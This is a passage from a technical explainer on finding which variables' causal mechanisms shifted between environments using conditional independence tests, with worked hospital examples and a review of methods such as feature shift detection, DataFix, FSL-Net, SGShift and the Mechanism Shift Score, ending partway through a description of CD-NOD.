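# Identifying which variables have shifted between environments using conditional independence tests

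## Environments, mechanisms and the question being asked

Data for one statistical problem often come from several settings, or environments, such as patient records from ten hospitals, income surveys from fifty US states, or sales figures from before and after a pandemic. The joint distribution of the variables usually differs between environments, which is called distribution shift. Some variables differ because the process that produces them works differently in the new environment. Others differ only because they depend on variables whose processes differ. A conditional independence (CI) test checks whether two variables are unrelated when a set of other variables is held fixed. Given some assumptions about how the variables cause one another, CI tests can distinguish these two kinds of variables.

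There is seldom any doubt that data from different environments differ. *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings* describes classifiers trained to identify which hospital an intensive-care patient came from, using 20 clinical variables. Their mean AUROC was 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. When hospitals are this easy to tell apart, another finding that their data differ has little practical use.

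Knowing where a change began helps engineers decide how to respond. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that predicts which customers are about to leave. When its customer activity figures shift, the cause may be a failed data-processing job that left stale numbers behind, in which case the engineers should repair the job. The customers may also be younger than before, in which case the model may need retraining. An alarm on the activity figures looks the same in both cases.

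Real hospital data show how far an inherited change can spread. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, compared the ten largest hospitals in a US intensive-care database and found a significant shift between every pair. They then estimated a causal graph with the hospital included as a variable. All fourteen features and the outcome depended on the hospital, directly or through other variables. The direct effects were fewer: age, race, three of the six vital signs and three of the six laboratory values. The other vital signs and laboratory values changed only because something upstream of them had. (These findings are only as good as the estimated graph, which the researchers offer as a compact record of independences and not as evidence about treatment effects.)

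A list of changed variables also helps in planning for future shifts. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the decision that does best under the worst distribution in a stated set, called the uncertainty set. Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025) use CI tests to decide which variables that set should allow to vary, in *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*.

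### Causal graphs and mechanisms

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly causes, and no loops. The direct causes of a variable are its parents. Given the graph, the joint distribution of all the variables splits into one factor per variable:

$$P(V_1,\dots,V_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(V_i \mid \text{parents of } V_i)$$

Each factor is a mechanism, which is the conditional distribution of a variable given its parents. If a variable has no parents, its mechanism is its marginal distribution.

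Probability theory alone allows many such factorisations, one for each ordering of the variables. The causal one is special because it rests on a claim about the world. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, treat each mechanism as an autonomous physical process, so that one can change without affecting the rest. A change of environment then replaces some factors and leaves the others unchanged. A shifted variable is one whose factor differs between at least two environments. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes*, note that if the joint distribution has changed, at least one factor must have changed too. The change may be in the form of the relationship, its strength or the amount of noise.

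A mechanism can change without changing any variable's mean. Budhathoki and colleagues give an example with two variables, where the first is standard normal and the second equals twice the first plus standard normal noise. They then replace twice the first with the cube of the first. The second variable's variance rises from 5 to 16, but its mean stays at zero, so comparing means would miss the change.

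This picture assumes that the arrows are the same in every environment, with only the mechanisms able to differ, and that no unrecorded variable is a common cause of two recorded ones. Real data can violate either assumption. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, call the second a strong assumption. The hypothesis in their title adds that only a small number of mechanisms change at a time. The actual number is an empirical matter and may not be small. In the hospital data of Singh and colleagues, seven of the fourteen features had a direct arrow from the hospital.

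### Two hospitals

A three-variable example makes the distinction exact. Suppose X is the severity of a patient's illness, M is a laboratory reading, and Y is the dose that doctors prescribe based on the reading. In hospital 0, X is standard normal, M equals X plus noise, and Y equals M plus noise. Both noises are standard normal and independent of each other and of X. Hospital 1 is identical except that its laboratory instrument reads one unit too high, so M equals X + 1 plus noise.

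| Variable | Parents | Mechanism in hospital 0 | Mechanism in hospital 1 | Mean in hospital 0 | Mean in hospital 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | none | normal, mean 0, variance 1 | the same | 0 | 0 |
| M | X | normal, mean X, variance 1 | normal, mean X + 1, variance 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | M | normal, mean M, variance 1 | the same | 0 | 1 |

Only M has shifted, although the means of M and Y both rise by 1 and comparing the hospitals one variable at a time would show two changes. Doctors in hospital 1 respond to a given reading the same way as those in hospital 0, so investigating their prescribing habits would not help, and it is the instrument that needs fixing.

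The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, leads to the same conclusion. Budhathoki and colleagues use the fact that the KL divergence between two joint distributions is the sum of the divergences between their mechanisms, each averaged over the parents' values in the new environment. For the two hospitals, the terms of this sum are 0 for X, 1/2 for M and 0 for Y. Comparing each variable's overall distribution without accounting for its parents gives 0, 1/4 and 1/6 instead, which makes Y's mechanism appear to have changed nearly as much as M's.

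### Covariate shift, and a change in the outcome given the inputs

An older way of classifying distribution shifts in machine learning starts from a prediction problem with inputs and an outcome. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the distribution of the outcome given the inputs does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls covariate shift the natural assumption when the inputs cause the outcome. In the other case, often called concept shift, the distribution of the outcome given the inputs changes.

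The remedy depends on what has shifted. Under covariate shift, a correctly specified model trained on enough data still predicts well in the new environment. A model too simple for the true relationship may fit well only for some inputs, and *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) recommends giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new data. When the relationship between inputs and outcome has changed, reweighting by inputs cannot repair the model.

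Comparing the inputs' distributions does not show which case applies. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict intensive-care mortality on data from a Dresden hospital and on the US database MIMIC-IV. The blood protein albumin had similar distributions in the two datasets, but its relationship to mortality differed. Higher albumin was associated with lower mortality in the US models, as in the medical literature, and with higher mortality in the Dresden models. The researchers suspect confounding factors peculiar to one dataset. Heart rate had much the same relationship to mortality in both.

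Concept shift can occur without a change in the outcome's mechanism. In the two-hospital example, the mechanism of Y is the same in both hospitals. If an analyst predicts Y from M, there is covariate shift, because the distribution of M differs between the hospitals but the distribution of Y given M does not. If nobody recorded M and the analyst predicts Y from X, the same hospitals show concept shift but no covariate shift. The distribution of X is the same in both, but the mean of Y given X is X in hospital 0 and X + 1 in hospital 1, so a model trained in hospital 0 will predict one unit too low in hospital 1.

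The older way of classifying shifts therefore depends on which variables were recorded. This is probably a large part of why concept shift is so common in tables of social and medical data. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, attribute its prevalence there to missing variables and hidden confounders. Asking which variables' mechanisms changed gives a more detailed answer, but it requires a causal graph and data on the variables in it.

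### The environment label

Standard methods can compare a conditional distribution across environments once the datasets are pooled into one table with an added column E, the environment label, which records where each row came from. In the example, E is 0 or 1.

Treating the environment as a variable has a long history under various names. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen, 2016) lists "force variables", "regime indicators" and "selection variables" among the predecessors of this idea, and explains it with a randomised drug trial. One can keep the treated and untreated patients in two datasets and test whether the outcome's distribution differs between them, or equivalently pool them into one dataset with a treatment column and test whether outcome and treatment are dependent.

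With further variables held fixed, the equivalence reads as follows. For any variable V and any conditioning set S (the variables that the test holds fixed),

$$V \perp\!\!\!\perp E \mid S \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P(V \mid S, E=e)\ \text{is the same for every environment } e$$

The left side means that V is independent of E given S, so once S is known, learning the environment does not change the distribution of V. The distribution of V given both S and the environment is that environment's own conditional distribution, so the independence holds exactly when these conditional distributions are the same in every environment. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Conditional Two-sample Test* (Boeken and Mooij, 2020) states this equivalence for two environments. Because of the equivalence, any CI test that can handle a label like E is a candidate for detecting shifts.

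When S is the set of V's parents, the right side means that V's mechanism is the same in every environment. A shifted variable is therefore one that still depends on E given its parents. In the example, X is independent of E, M depends on E given X, and Y is independent of E given M. Y does depend on E without conditioning, so the conditioning set determines whether a test is about the mechanism or something else.

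In the graph, E becomes an extra variable with an arrow to each shifted variable. For the two hospitals, this adds E → M to X → M → Y, so the change reaches Y through M. Huang and colleagues call E a surrogate, meaning that it stands in for whatever unrecorded quantities differ between the environments. The arrow does not mean that a hospital's number causes anything.

The equivalence holds only if the environments overlap. If one hospital treats only children and the other only adults, there is no age at which to compare them, so we cannot say definitively whether the outcome given age has changed. Lee, Cha and Kim (2026) therefore assume in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* that the conditioning variables can take the same values in both groups. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that without this overlap, the usual definition of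 concept shift breaks down and no amount of data can estimate it. The earlier two-hospital example meets this condition because a normally distributed variable can take any value in either hospital.

The theory behind CI tests usually assumes that every row, including its label, is an independent random draw, but a study with 500 patients from each hospital fixes those numbers beforehand. Lee and colleagues address this by drawing the first group's size from a binomial distribution, with a total slightly below the number of patients available, and dropping the patients left over. A CI test on the remaining rows keeps its large-sample guarantees.

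### What a test reports

The analyst sees only samples from the true distributions, and samples from identical distributions still differ by chance. A test therefore starts from the null hypothesis that nothing has changed, which for M means that M is independent of E given X. The test computes one number from the data, the test statistic, which tends to be larger the more the data conflict with the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value falls below a threshold chosen in advance, commonly 0.05, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis and lists the variable as shifted.

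Such a decision can be wrong in two ways. A false positive, or Type I error, is a rejection when nothing has shifted. A valid test with a threshold of 0.05 produces a false positive in at most 5 per cent of the cases where the null hypothesis is true. The other error is to miss a real shift. A test's power is the probability that it detects a shift that exists. Failing to reject is evidence that a mechanism stayed the same only if the power was high.

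Suppose an analyst knows that M equals X plus a constant plus standard normal noise, and only needs to find out whether the constant differs between the hospitals. She can compare the average of M − X in the two samples. With ten patients from each hospital, an observed difference of exactly 1 has a p-value of about 0.025, so she rejects the hypothesis that the constants are equal. But the observed difference varies from sample to sample, and if the true difference is 1, her power is only about 61 per cent. With 25 patients from each hospital, it is about 94 per cent. The same comparison for Y, using Y − M, would give a false positive in 5 per cent of studies at either sample size. Usually the analyst must also learn from the data how M depends on X, which makes the task harder.

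## Testing one variable at a time, and what to hold fixed

An analyst who has a causal graph can look for shifted variables one at a time, by testing whether each variable still depends on the environment label given its parents. Avery and colleagues set this out as an algorithm, which they credit to Budhathoki and colleagues. The inputs are a causal graph, a training dataset and one or more other datasets that may have shifted. For each of the other datasets, the analyst takes these steps:

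1. Pool the dataset with the training data.
2. Add a column for the environment label, with 1 in the rows from the training data and −1 in the rest.
3. Look up each variable's parents in the graph.
4. Test whether each variable is independent of the label given its parents.
5. Add every variable with a p-value below 0.05 to the list of shifted variables.

The values 1 and −1 only label the datasets, so 0 and 1 would work equally well. If a variable has no parents, step 4 just compares its distribution in the two datasets. Any CI test works, and Avery and colleagues use a kernel-based one. Comparing five datasets with the training data on ten variables takes fifty tests. In principle, the analyst does not need to compare the five datasets with one another, because two environments whose mechanisms both match the training data also match each other.

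Fifty tests give many chances of a false positive, so the algorithm allows for a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction, for example, divides the threshold by the number of tests. A comment in the published pseudocode divides the p-value instead, which would make the test more lenient. With three variables, any p-value below 0.15 would count as a shift.

The analyst must know each variable's parents in the causal graph. Avery and colleagues call this their strongest assumption, and defend it for fields such as medicine, where trials and earlier studies have established much of the graph. They would limit algorithms that learn a graph from data to filling in the last few arrows.

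### Three conditioning sets for the two hospitals

In the two-hospital example, illness severity X affects the laboratory reading M, which affects the dose Y, and the instrument in hospital 1 reads one unit too high. Even if the analyst has so much data that her tests make no errors, her list of shifted variables depends on which variables she holds fixed.

If she holds nothing fixed, she compares marginal distributions and flags M and Y, whose means are both one unit higher in hospital 1.

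If she holds each variable's parents fixed, she is comparing mechanisms. She flags only M, which is correct.

She might instead hold all the other variables fixed, which requires no graph and may look like the most cautious choice. Y passes this test because X adds no information about Y once M is known. M differs by standard normal noise from X in hospital 0 and from X + 1 in hospital 1, and Y differs from M by independent standard normal noise. The mean of M given X and Y is therefore a simple average, (X + Y)/2 in hospital 0 and (X + Y + 1)/2 in hospital 1. She flags M because this mean differs between the hospitals.

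For X, the dose adds nothing once she knows M. The covariance of X and M is 1 and the variance of M is 2, so the usual formula for jointly normal variables gives

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid M] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,M)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)}\,(M-\mathbb{E}[M]) = \frac{M-\mathbb{E}[M]}{2}$$

This is M/2 in hospital 0 and (M − 1)/2 in hospital 1. She flags X, although the patients in the two hospitals are equally ill.

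| Variable | Mean, holding nothing fixed | Mean given parents | Mean given all other variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 in both | 0 in both | M/2, then (M − 1)/2 |
| M | 0, then 1 | X, then X + 1 | (X + Y)/2, then (X + Y + 1)/2 |
| Y | 0, then 1 | M in both | M in both |
| Variables flagged | M and Y | M | X and M |

(Where a cell has two values, hospital 0 comes first. The variances are the same in both hospitals throughout.)

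### The general rule

The false alarm about X arises because M is a common effect of the patient's illness and the hospital's instrument. A patient with a reading of 2 has an expected severity of 1 in hospital 0, but only 0.5 in hospital 1, where the instrument accounts for one of the two units. Severity is therefore related to hospital among patients with the same reading, even though the two are unrelated among patients as a whole.

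Perry and colleagues add the environment label E to the causal graph and prove that the distribution of a variable V given a conditioning set S differs between environments exactly when S leaves open at least one path between E and V. A path may follow arrows in either direction. Holding a variable fixed usually closes the paths that run through it. The exception is a variable where two arrows on the path meet, as at M in E → M ← X. Such a path is closed until the analyst holds fixed M or anything that M causes.

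If the conditioning set contains only parents and children of V, there are just three ways for V's conditional distribution to change:

- E has an arrow to V, so V's own mechanism has shifted.
- The conditioning set omits a parent of V that is still connected to E.
- The conditioning set includes a child of V that is connected to E.

Comparing marginals flags Y because it doesn't condition on Y's parent M, while holding everything else fixed flags X because it conditions on X's child M. Conditioning on exactly V's parents avoids both errors, so a shift in V's own mechanism is the only remaining explanation for a difference between environments.

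The same rule predicts the false alarms in larger graphs. Comparing marginals flags the shifted variables and everything downstream of them. Holding everything else fixed flags the shifted variables and all their parents, so if a single faulty instrument's reading has ten parents, eleven variables are flagged. With unlimited data, holding other variables fixed along with V's parents does no harm as long as V does not affect them. An analyst who knows only the order of events could therefore hold fixed everything that came before V, though a larger conditioning set usually makes the test harder in practice.

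The rule relies on faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only where the graph implies it. Faithfulness fails when two changes cancel. Suppose the doctors in hospital 1 know about the faulty instrument and subtract one unit from every reading before prescribing. The mechanism of Y has now shifted too, but Y has mean 0 and variance 3 in both hospitals, so comparing marginals misses the shift. But given M, the mean of Y is M in hospital 0 and M − 1 in hospital 1, so the test given parents detects it. That test does not need faithfulness because it compares the mechanisms directly.

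Leest and colleagues describe a method for measuring how much a shifted mechanism matters for the rest of the system, which a test result does not show. The method fits a model of every mechanism in an earlier and a current period, swaps in the current mechanisms for some of the variables, and calculates how much each one contributes to the shift. In the original two-hospital example, swapping in hospital 1's mechanism for M raises the mean of Y from 0 to 1, while swapping in its mechanism for X or Y changes nothing.

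### Compromised sensors

Holding all other variables fixed gives the wrong list for the two hospitals, but it suits some other problems. Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2020), in *Feature Shift Detection*, use it to find which sensors in a network an attacker has taken over. They assume that no sensor's value causes another's, though the readings are still related, as with two vibration sensors placed near each other. An attacker can replay a sensor's data from the previous day without changing its marginal distribution, but if she controls only some of the sensors, she cannot make the replayed values agree with the others.

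For each sensor, the null hypothesis is that its distribution given all the other sensors is the same in new data as in clean reference data. The test statistic estimates the distance between these two conditional distributions, averaged over the values of the other sensors. Kulinski and colleagues compute it in three main ways:

- Find the rows in each dataset where the other sensors' values are closest to a given point, and compare the tested sensor's values in the two groups. The measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.
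- Fit a multivariate normal distribution to each dataset, and calculate the KS statistic from samples of the fitted distributions.
- Fit the same normal distributions, but compare their scores, meaning the gradients of their log densities.

The score is much quicker to compute because of a simple identity. If $x_j$ is the tested sensor's value and $x_{-j}$ the values of all the others, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\log p(x_j \mid x_{-j}) = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\big[\log p(x)-\log p(x_{-j})\big] = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\log p(x)$$

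The term $\log p(x_{-j})$ drops out because it does not involve $x_j$. One gradient of the joint density therefore gives the statistics for all the sensors.

Kulinski and colleagues set alarm thresholds by repeatedly drawing two datasets from the pooled data, which simulates the absence of a shift. If any sensor's statistic exceeds its threshold, they identify the sensor with the largest statistic as compromised.

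The experiments used simulated networks of 25 sensors, where an attack shuffled the values of one sensor. Attacks were easier to detect when the other sensors predicted the attacked one well, as measured by mutual information. When the mutual information was 0.2, the highest level tested, the score method caught and correctly located 96 per cent of attacks, and 93 per cent of its alarms were right. At 0.01 it caught only 13 per cent. The nearest-neighbour method caught 36 per cent at that level, but more than half of its alarms were wrong. Comparing marginals caught essentially no attacks at any level. The score method took 0.04 seconds per test, against 1.4 seconds for the KS statistic with fitted normals and 2.2 seconds for nearest neighbours.

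The score method did worse on real data. It raised an alarm every time on time-ordered records of household energy use, gas sensor readings and COVID-19 deaths, because these data drift even without an attack. When Kulinski and colleagues adjusted the threshold to allow for drift, the method detected fewer than one attack in ten on each dataset. A test of this kind cannot distinguish an attack from an ordinary change in the surroundings.

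A replayed sensor also affects its neighbours' tests, so choosing the largest statistic matters, rather than listing every rejection. The neighbours' readings no longer agree with the replayed ones, which changes the neighbours' conditional distributions too. The attacked sensor usually has the largest statistic because it disagrees with all the others. With only two sensors, it would be impossible to tell which one the attacker had shuffled.

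A variant of the two-hospital example shows when this approach is the right one. Suppose hospital 1's instrument is accurate and its doctors see the true readings, but someone later adds one unit to every reading in the data file, so the recorded reading is no longer the one the doctors responded to. Given the recorded M, the mean of Y is M in hospital 0 and M − 1 in hospital 1, so the test given parents wrongly flags Y along with M. The score method correctly picks M, because the squared differences between the two hospitals' scores are 1 for X, 4 for M and 1 for Y. With the faulty instrument they are 1 for X, 1 for M and 0 for Y, so X and M tie and the method cannot identify whether the patients' illness or the instrument changed.

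Testing each variable with all the others held fixed, then picking the one with the largest statistic, works when the shift is a recording error that affected no other variables. If people or processes responded to the changed value, the analyst needs to hold fixed only each variable's parents (its direct causes) when testing it.

### Datasets with thousands of variables

*Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2023) also avoids using a graph. It defines the shifted variables as the smallest set whose removal makes the two datasets' distributions agree. Its method, DataFix, trains a random forest classifier to tell the datasets apart, removes the variables that helped most, and repeats until the classifier can no longer tell them apart. DataFix assumes that fewer than half of the variables are corrupted. If half are corrupted,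 and each half looks normal on its own, no method can tell which half is corrupted.

For the altered data file, removing M is enough to make the remaining data match across hospitals. For the faulty instrument, the doses still differ after M is removed, so the smallest set is M and Y. Even a perfect search under this definition would therefore include a variable that changed only because another variable did.

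| Method | Faulty instrument, doctors respond to it | Altered data file, doctors saw true readings |
|---|---|---|
| Compare marginals | M and Y | M |
| Test given parents | M | M and Y |
| Test given all others, list every rejection | X and M | X, M and Y |
| Test given all others, take the largest score statistic | tie between X and M | M |
| Find the smallest set to remove | M and Y | M |

DataFix is slow on large datasets because it must train new classifiers each time. In *Feature Shift Localization Network*, the same group (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition but trains a single neural network, FSL-Net, in advance. They trained it on 1,350 datasets in which they had corrupted some of the columns. Given two new datasets, FSL-Net summarises each with means, histograms and learned features, compares the summaries, estimates the probability that each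 variable is corrupted, and flags those above 0.5.

The researchers tested FSL-Net on twelve other datasets with between 8 and 198,473 variables, after corrupting 5, 10 or 25 per cent of the columns in each. Its mean F-1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.894. DataFix was about as accurate but took 36 times as long on average. On the largest dataset, which contains dog DNA, DataFix took up to nine hours and FSL-Net took 12 minutes.

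The conditional tests of Kulinski and colleagues scored well below both, even though they received the true number of corrupted variables. Part of this gap arose because some tests did not finish on the larger datasets within the 30-hour limit, and Barrabés and colleagues gave those runs the lowest score that any competing method got in the same experiment. The tests scored higher when compared by medians, which avoids this problem, but still below FSL-Net. The conditional tests did detect corruptions that changed only the correlations between variables, which methods that examine one variable at a time missed completely. FSL-Net was weak on subtle corruptions, such as adding a little noise or replacing values with predictions from similar rows, and DataFix did better on these.

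FSL-Net's speed makes it attractive for screening very wide datasets, but it has two drawbacks as a replacement for CI tests. A cut-off of 0.5 on an estimated probability does not limit the false positive rate as a cut-off on a valid p-value does. The benchmark also contains only cases like the altered data file, because the researchers corrupted columns of finished datasets, where no other variable could respond to the change. The F-1 score of 0.894 therefore shows that FSL-Net finds corrupted columns well, but not that it can separate shifted variables from those downstream of them.

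### Inputs through which an outcome's distribution changed

Someone whose prediction model has stopped working may care about only one conditional distribution, that of the outcome given the inputs. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, start from a model trained in one environment, the source, that does worse in another, the target. Their method, SGShift, looks for the inputs through which the relationship with the outcome changed. If w stands for all the inputs, the change at w is

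$$\Delta(w)=g\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[Y\mid w]\big)-g\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[Y\mid w]\big)$$

where g is a fixed rescaling, such as log-odds for a yes-or-no outcome. The goal is a small set of inputs that is enough to calculate Δ(w) approximately.

An obvious approach would be to fit a model in each environment and subtract one from the other. But both models contain errors, which can make the difference appear to depend on many inputs when it really depends on a few, and there may be too little target data to fit a second model well. SGShift keeps the source model h as it is and fits only a correction to it, using the n data points from the target:

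$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{loss}\big(h(w_i)+w_i^{\top}\delta,\ Y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_j|\delta_j|$$

The penalty λ makes most of the coefficients δ exactly zero, and the method selects the inputs whose coefficients are not zero. A variant called SGShift-K guards against false discoveries by creating a synthetic copy of each input, called a knockoff. The knockoff is related to the other inputs in the same way as the original but has no further connection with the outcome. SGShift-K selects an input only if it contributes clearly more than its knockoff.

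Lyu and colleagues tested this on three healthcare datasets, using simulated outcomes so that they knew which inputs' effects had changed. When few effects had changed, SGShift-K separated those inputs from the rest with an average AUROC between 0.86 and 0.99, depending on the dataset and on whether the model was the same type as the simulator. The best competing method in each case scored between 0.76 and 0.83. SGShift-K also scored between 0.82 and 0.95 when the effects of over 60 per cent of the inputs had changed, although the method assumes that only a few change. On one dataset, 100 target patients were enough to find over half of the inputs whose effects had changed, at a false positive rate of 5 per cent.

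SGShift-K was also applied to real data on COVID-19 hospitalisation from before and after the Omicron variant. It ranked respiratory failure highest among the inputs, and respiratory failure had a weaker association with hospitalisation after Omicron. This fits medical evidence that Omicron infects lung cells less effectively than the earlier Delta variant.

SGShift can select an input that is not a shifted variable. Suppose hospital 1's instrument doubles the contribution of severity X, so that M equals 2X plus noise, and the analyst predicts the dose Y from X because nobody recorded M. The expected dose is X in hospital 0 and 2X in hospital 1. The difference is X, so SGShift should select X, although the change is in the instrument. If the analyst had M and included it as an input, there would be no change to explain. The original fault adds one unit to every reading. If M is again unrecorded,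 the expected dose differs by 1 between the hospitals at every level of severity, and no input accounts for the difference.

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that SGShift detects differences in prediction and is not designed to identify causal mechanisms. It comes closest to identifying them when the inputs are exactly the outcome's parents, because the conditional distribution it examines is then the outcome's mechanism. An analyst whose CI test has flagged Y could use SGShift to find which parent's effect on Y has changed.

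## When the causal graph is unknown or incomplete

An analyst without the causal graph does not know each variable's parents, but can try to learn the graph from data. However, data from a single environment usually fit several graphs equally well, and those graphs can lead to different lists of shifted variables.

### Graphs that fit the same data

Within either hospital of the running example, illness severity X, the laboratory reading M and the dose Y are all correlated, and X and Y are independent given M. The analyst can conclude that no arrow joins X and Y directly. She can also rule out X → M ← Y, because X and Y would then be uncorrelated. Three graphs remain:

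- X → M → Y, the true graph
- X ← M → Y, where the reading causes both severity and dose
- X ← M ← Y, the true graph with both arrows reversed

Collecting data from more patients does not help, since each graph can reproduce the distribution exactly. The reversed graph reproduces hospital 0's distribution if Y is normal with mean 0 and variance 3, M equals 2Y/3 plus noise with variance 2/3, and X equals M/2 plus noise with variance 1/2.

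Graphs that imply the same conditional independences form a Markov equivalence class. They connect the same pairs of variables and agree wherever arrows from two unconnected variables meet, but their other arrows may point in different directions. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) uses a chain of this form to show how much such a class leaves undecided. In the hospital example, making patients one unit sicker raises the expected dose by one unit under the true graph and has no effect under the other two. Here the order of events would identify the true graph, because patients fall ill before anyone measures or treats them. Many datasets have no such order, for example when a laboratory measures a cell's proteins all at once.

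A wrongly directed arrow also changes which variables are flagged as shifted. If the analyst believes that M causes both X and Y, she tests X given M. This produces the false alarm about X described earlier, so she flags X as well as M. If she believes the reversed graph, she also tests Y with nothing held fixed, and M given Y. The mean of Y rises from 0 to 1, and the mean of M given Y goes from 2Y/3 to (2Y + 1)/3, so she flags all three variables. She would then conclude that the patients, the laboratory and the prescribing had all changed, when the only change was a faulty instrument.

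With unlimited data and faithfulness (no cancelling changes), errors of this kind can only add unshifted variables to the list. Perry and colleagues prove that a variable whose mechanism shifted will also fail its test under any other graph. Without faithfulness, a wrong graph can also hide a shift. If the doctors in hospital 1 correct for the faulty instrument, as in the earlier example, an analyst who believes the reversed graph tests Y without conditioning on any other variable and misses the change in prescribing.

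Assumptions about the noise can sometimes pick out one graph from the class. All three noise terms in the example have variance 1, and an analyst who knew they were equal could recover the arrows from one hospital's data. The variances of X, M and Y are 1, 2 and 3, and the variable with the smallest variance must be the one without parents. But Ni points out that this argument depends on the units of measurement, so rescaling the reading can break it. Another approach, LiNGAM, works for linear relationships with noise that is not normal, so it would fail here. Differences between environments can also provide information about the graph, and using them does not require knowing the shape of the noise.

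### Choosing the graph with the fewest changes

The true graph explains the difference between the two hospitals with one changed mechanism, while the other two graphs would require two and three changed mechanisms. This is a reason to prefer the true graph under the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which is that only a few mechanisms change at a time. Perry and colleagues use a weaker formal version, which requires only that each environment change at least one mechanism but not all of them.

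Their Mechanism Shift Score (MSS) counts the changes that a candidate graph G implies, over all d variables and all pairs of environments:

$$\mathrm{MSS}(G)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\ \sum_{e<e'}\mathbb{1}\big[P^{e}(V_j\mid \text{parents of } V_j \text{ in } G)\neq P^{e'}(V_j\mid \text{parents of } V_j \text{ in } G)\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the two conditional distributions differ and 0 otherwise. The analyst computes the score for every graph in the equivalence class and chooses the graph with the lowest score.

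Adding a third hospital shows why the score compares environments in pairs. Suppose hospital 2 has an accurate instrument, but its patients are two units sicker on average, so X has mean 2.

| Graph | Changed between 0 and 1 | Changed between 0 and 2 | Changed between 1 and 2 | MSS | Changed somewhere among the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → M → Y | M | X | X and M | 4 | X and M |
| X ← M → Y | X and M | X and M | X and M | 6 | X and M |
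| X ← M ← Y | all three | all three | all three | 9 | all three |

If the analyst pools all three hospitals and asks only which mechanisms changed somewhere, the first two graphs tie, but the pairwise count separates them. Adding environments makes the problem with pooling worse, because eventually every mechanism changes in at least one of them.

The true graph always has the lowest score, though other graphs may share it. If each mechanism differs between any two environments with the same probability ρ, and the equivalence class contains K graphs, the guarantee for n environments is

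$$\Pr(\text{only the true graph has the lowest score})\ \ge\ 1-K\,\big(1-\rho(1-\rho)\big)^{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}$$

The exponent comes from splitting the environments into separate pairs. A pair can distinguish two graphs if one relevant mechanism changed and another did not, which happens with probability at least ρ(1 − ρ). For the three graphs above, the formula gives 95 per cent certainty with 30 environments if ρ = 1/2, and with 88 if ρ = 0.1. This bound is pessimistic, since two hospitals were enough in the example. The name "sparse" is also slightly misleading, because the guarantee is best when half of the mechanisms differ and poor when almost none or almost all do.

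The proof assumes that the analyst can tell without error whether two distributions differ. To see what happens with real tests, Perry and colleagues simulated random graphs of six variables, with an arrow between any two with probability 0.3. Each graph had three environments with 500 data points each, and two mechanisms shifted per environment. The relationships were mostly nonlinear, mixing squares, cubes and other curves. They repeated each setting 50 times with three tests:

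- the kernel conditional independence test (KCI), which can detect nonlinear dependence
- the Fisher-Z test, which looks for partial correlation and therefore suits linear relationships
- a test that fits a smooth additive regression and checks whether its residuals look alike across environments

Fisher-Z did noticeably worse than the other two, presumably because the relationships were nonlinear. KCI gave the best balance between directing many arrows and directing them correctly. Its score also recovered more arrows as the number of environments grew, whereas a method that pooled all the data directed no more arrows than were already directed in the equivalence class. A rival method that assumes linear relationships but compares environments in pairs came surprisingly close to KCI, which suggests that the pairwise comparison mattered a good deal.

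Perry and colleagues also tried a "soft" score that adds up 1 minus the p-value instead of counting rejections. It directed more arrows but got more of them wrong. This is unsurprising, because one graph nearly always has the lowest soft score, even when counting rejections would leave a tie.

All these methods started from the true equivalence class, so the simulations don't measure errors in deciding which variables are connected. The one test on real data, measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells under nine experimental conditions, has the same limitation because it started from the equivalence class of a published network. The score with KCI selected a single graph, and most of its arrows matched the published ones. The exceptions included the arrow between the proteins Mek and Raf, which several other methods also reverse, and arrows that may belong to feedback loops, which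 a graph without loops cannot represent.

Perry and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity is hard to verify. The score cannot verify it either, because an analyst who chooses the graph with the fewest changes will tend to get a short list of shifted variables, so a short list is not evidence that few mechanisms changed.

### Learning the arrows and the shifts together

A method called CD-NOD, from Huang and colleagues, does not need the equivalence class in advance. It treats the environment label E as one more variable and learns the connections among all of them at once:

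1. Join every pair of variables, including E, with an undirected edge.
2. Remove the edge between a variable and E if they are independent given some set of the other variables.
3. Remove the edge between two other variables if they are independent given some set, which may include E.
4. Point every remaining edge at E away from E, and use these arrows to direct others.

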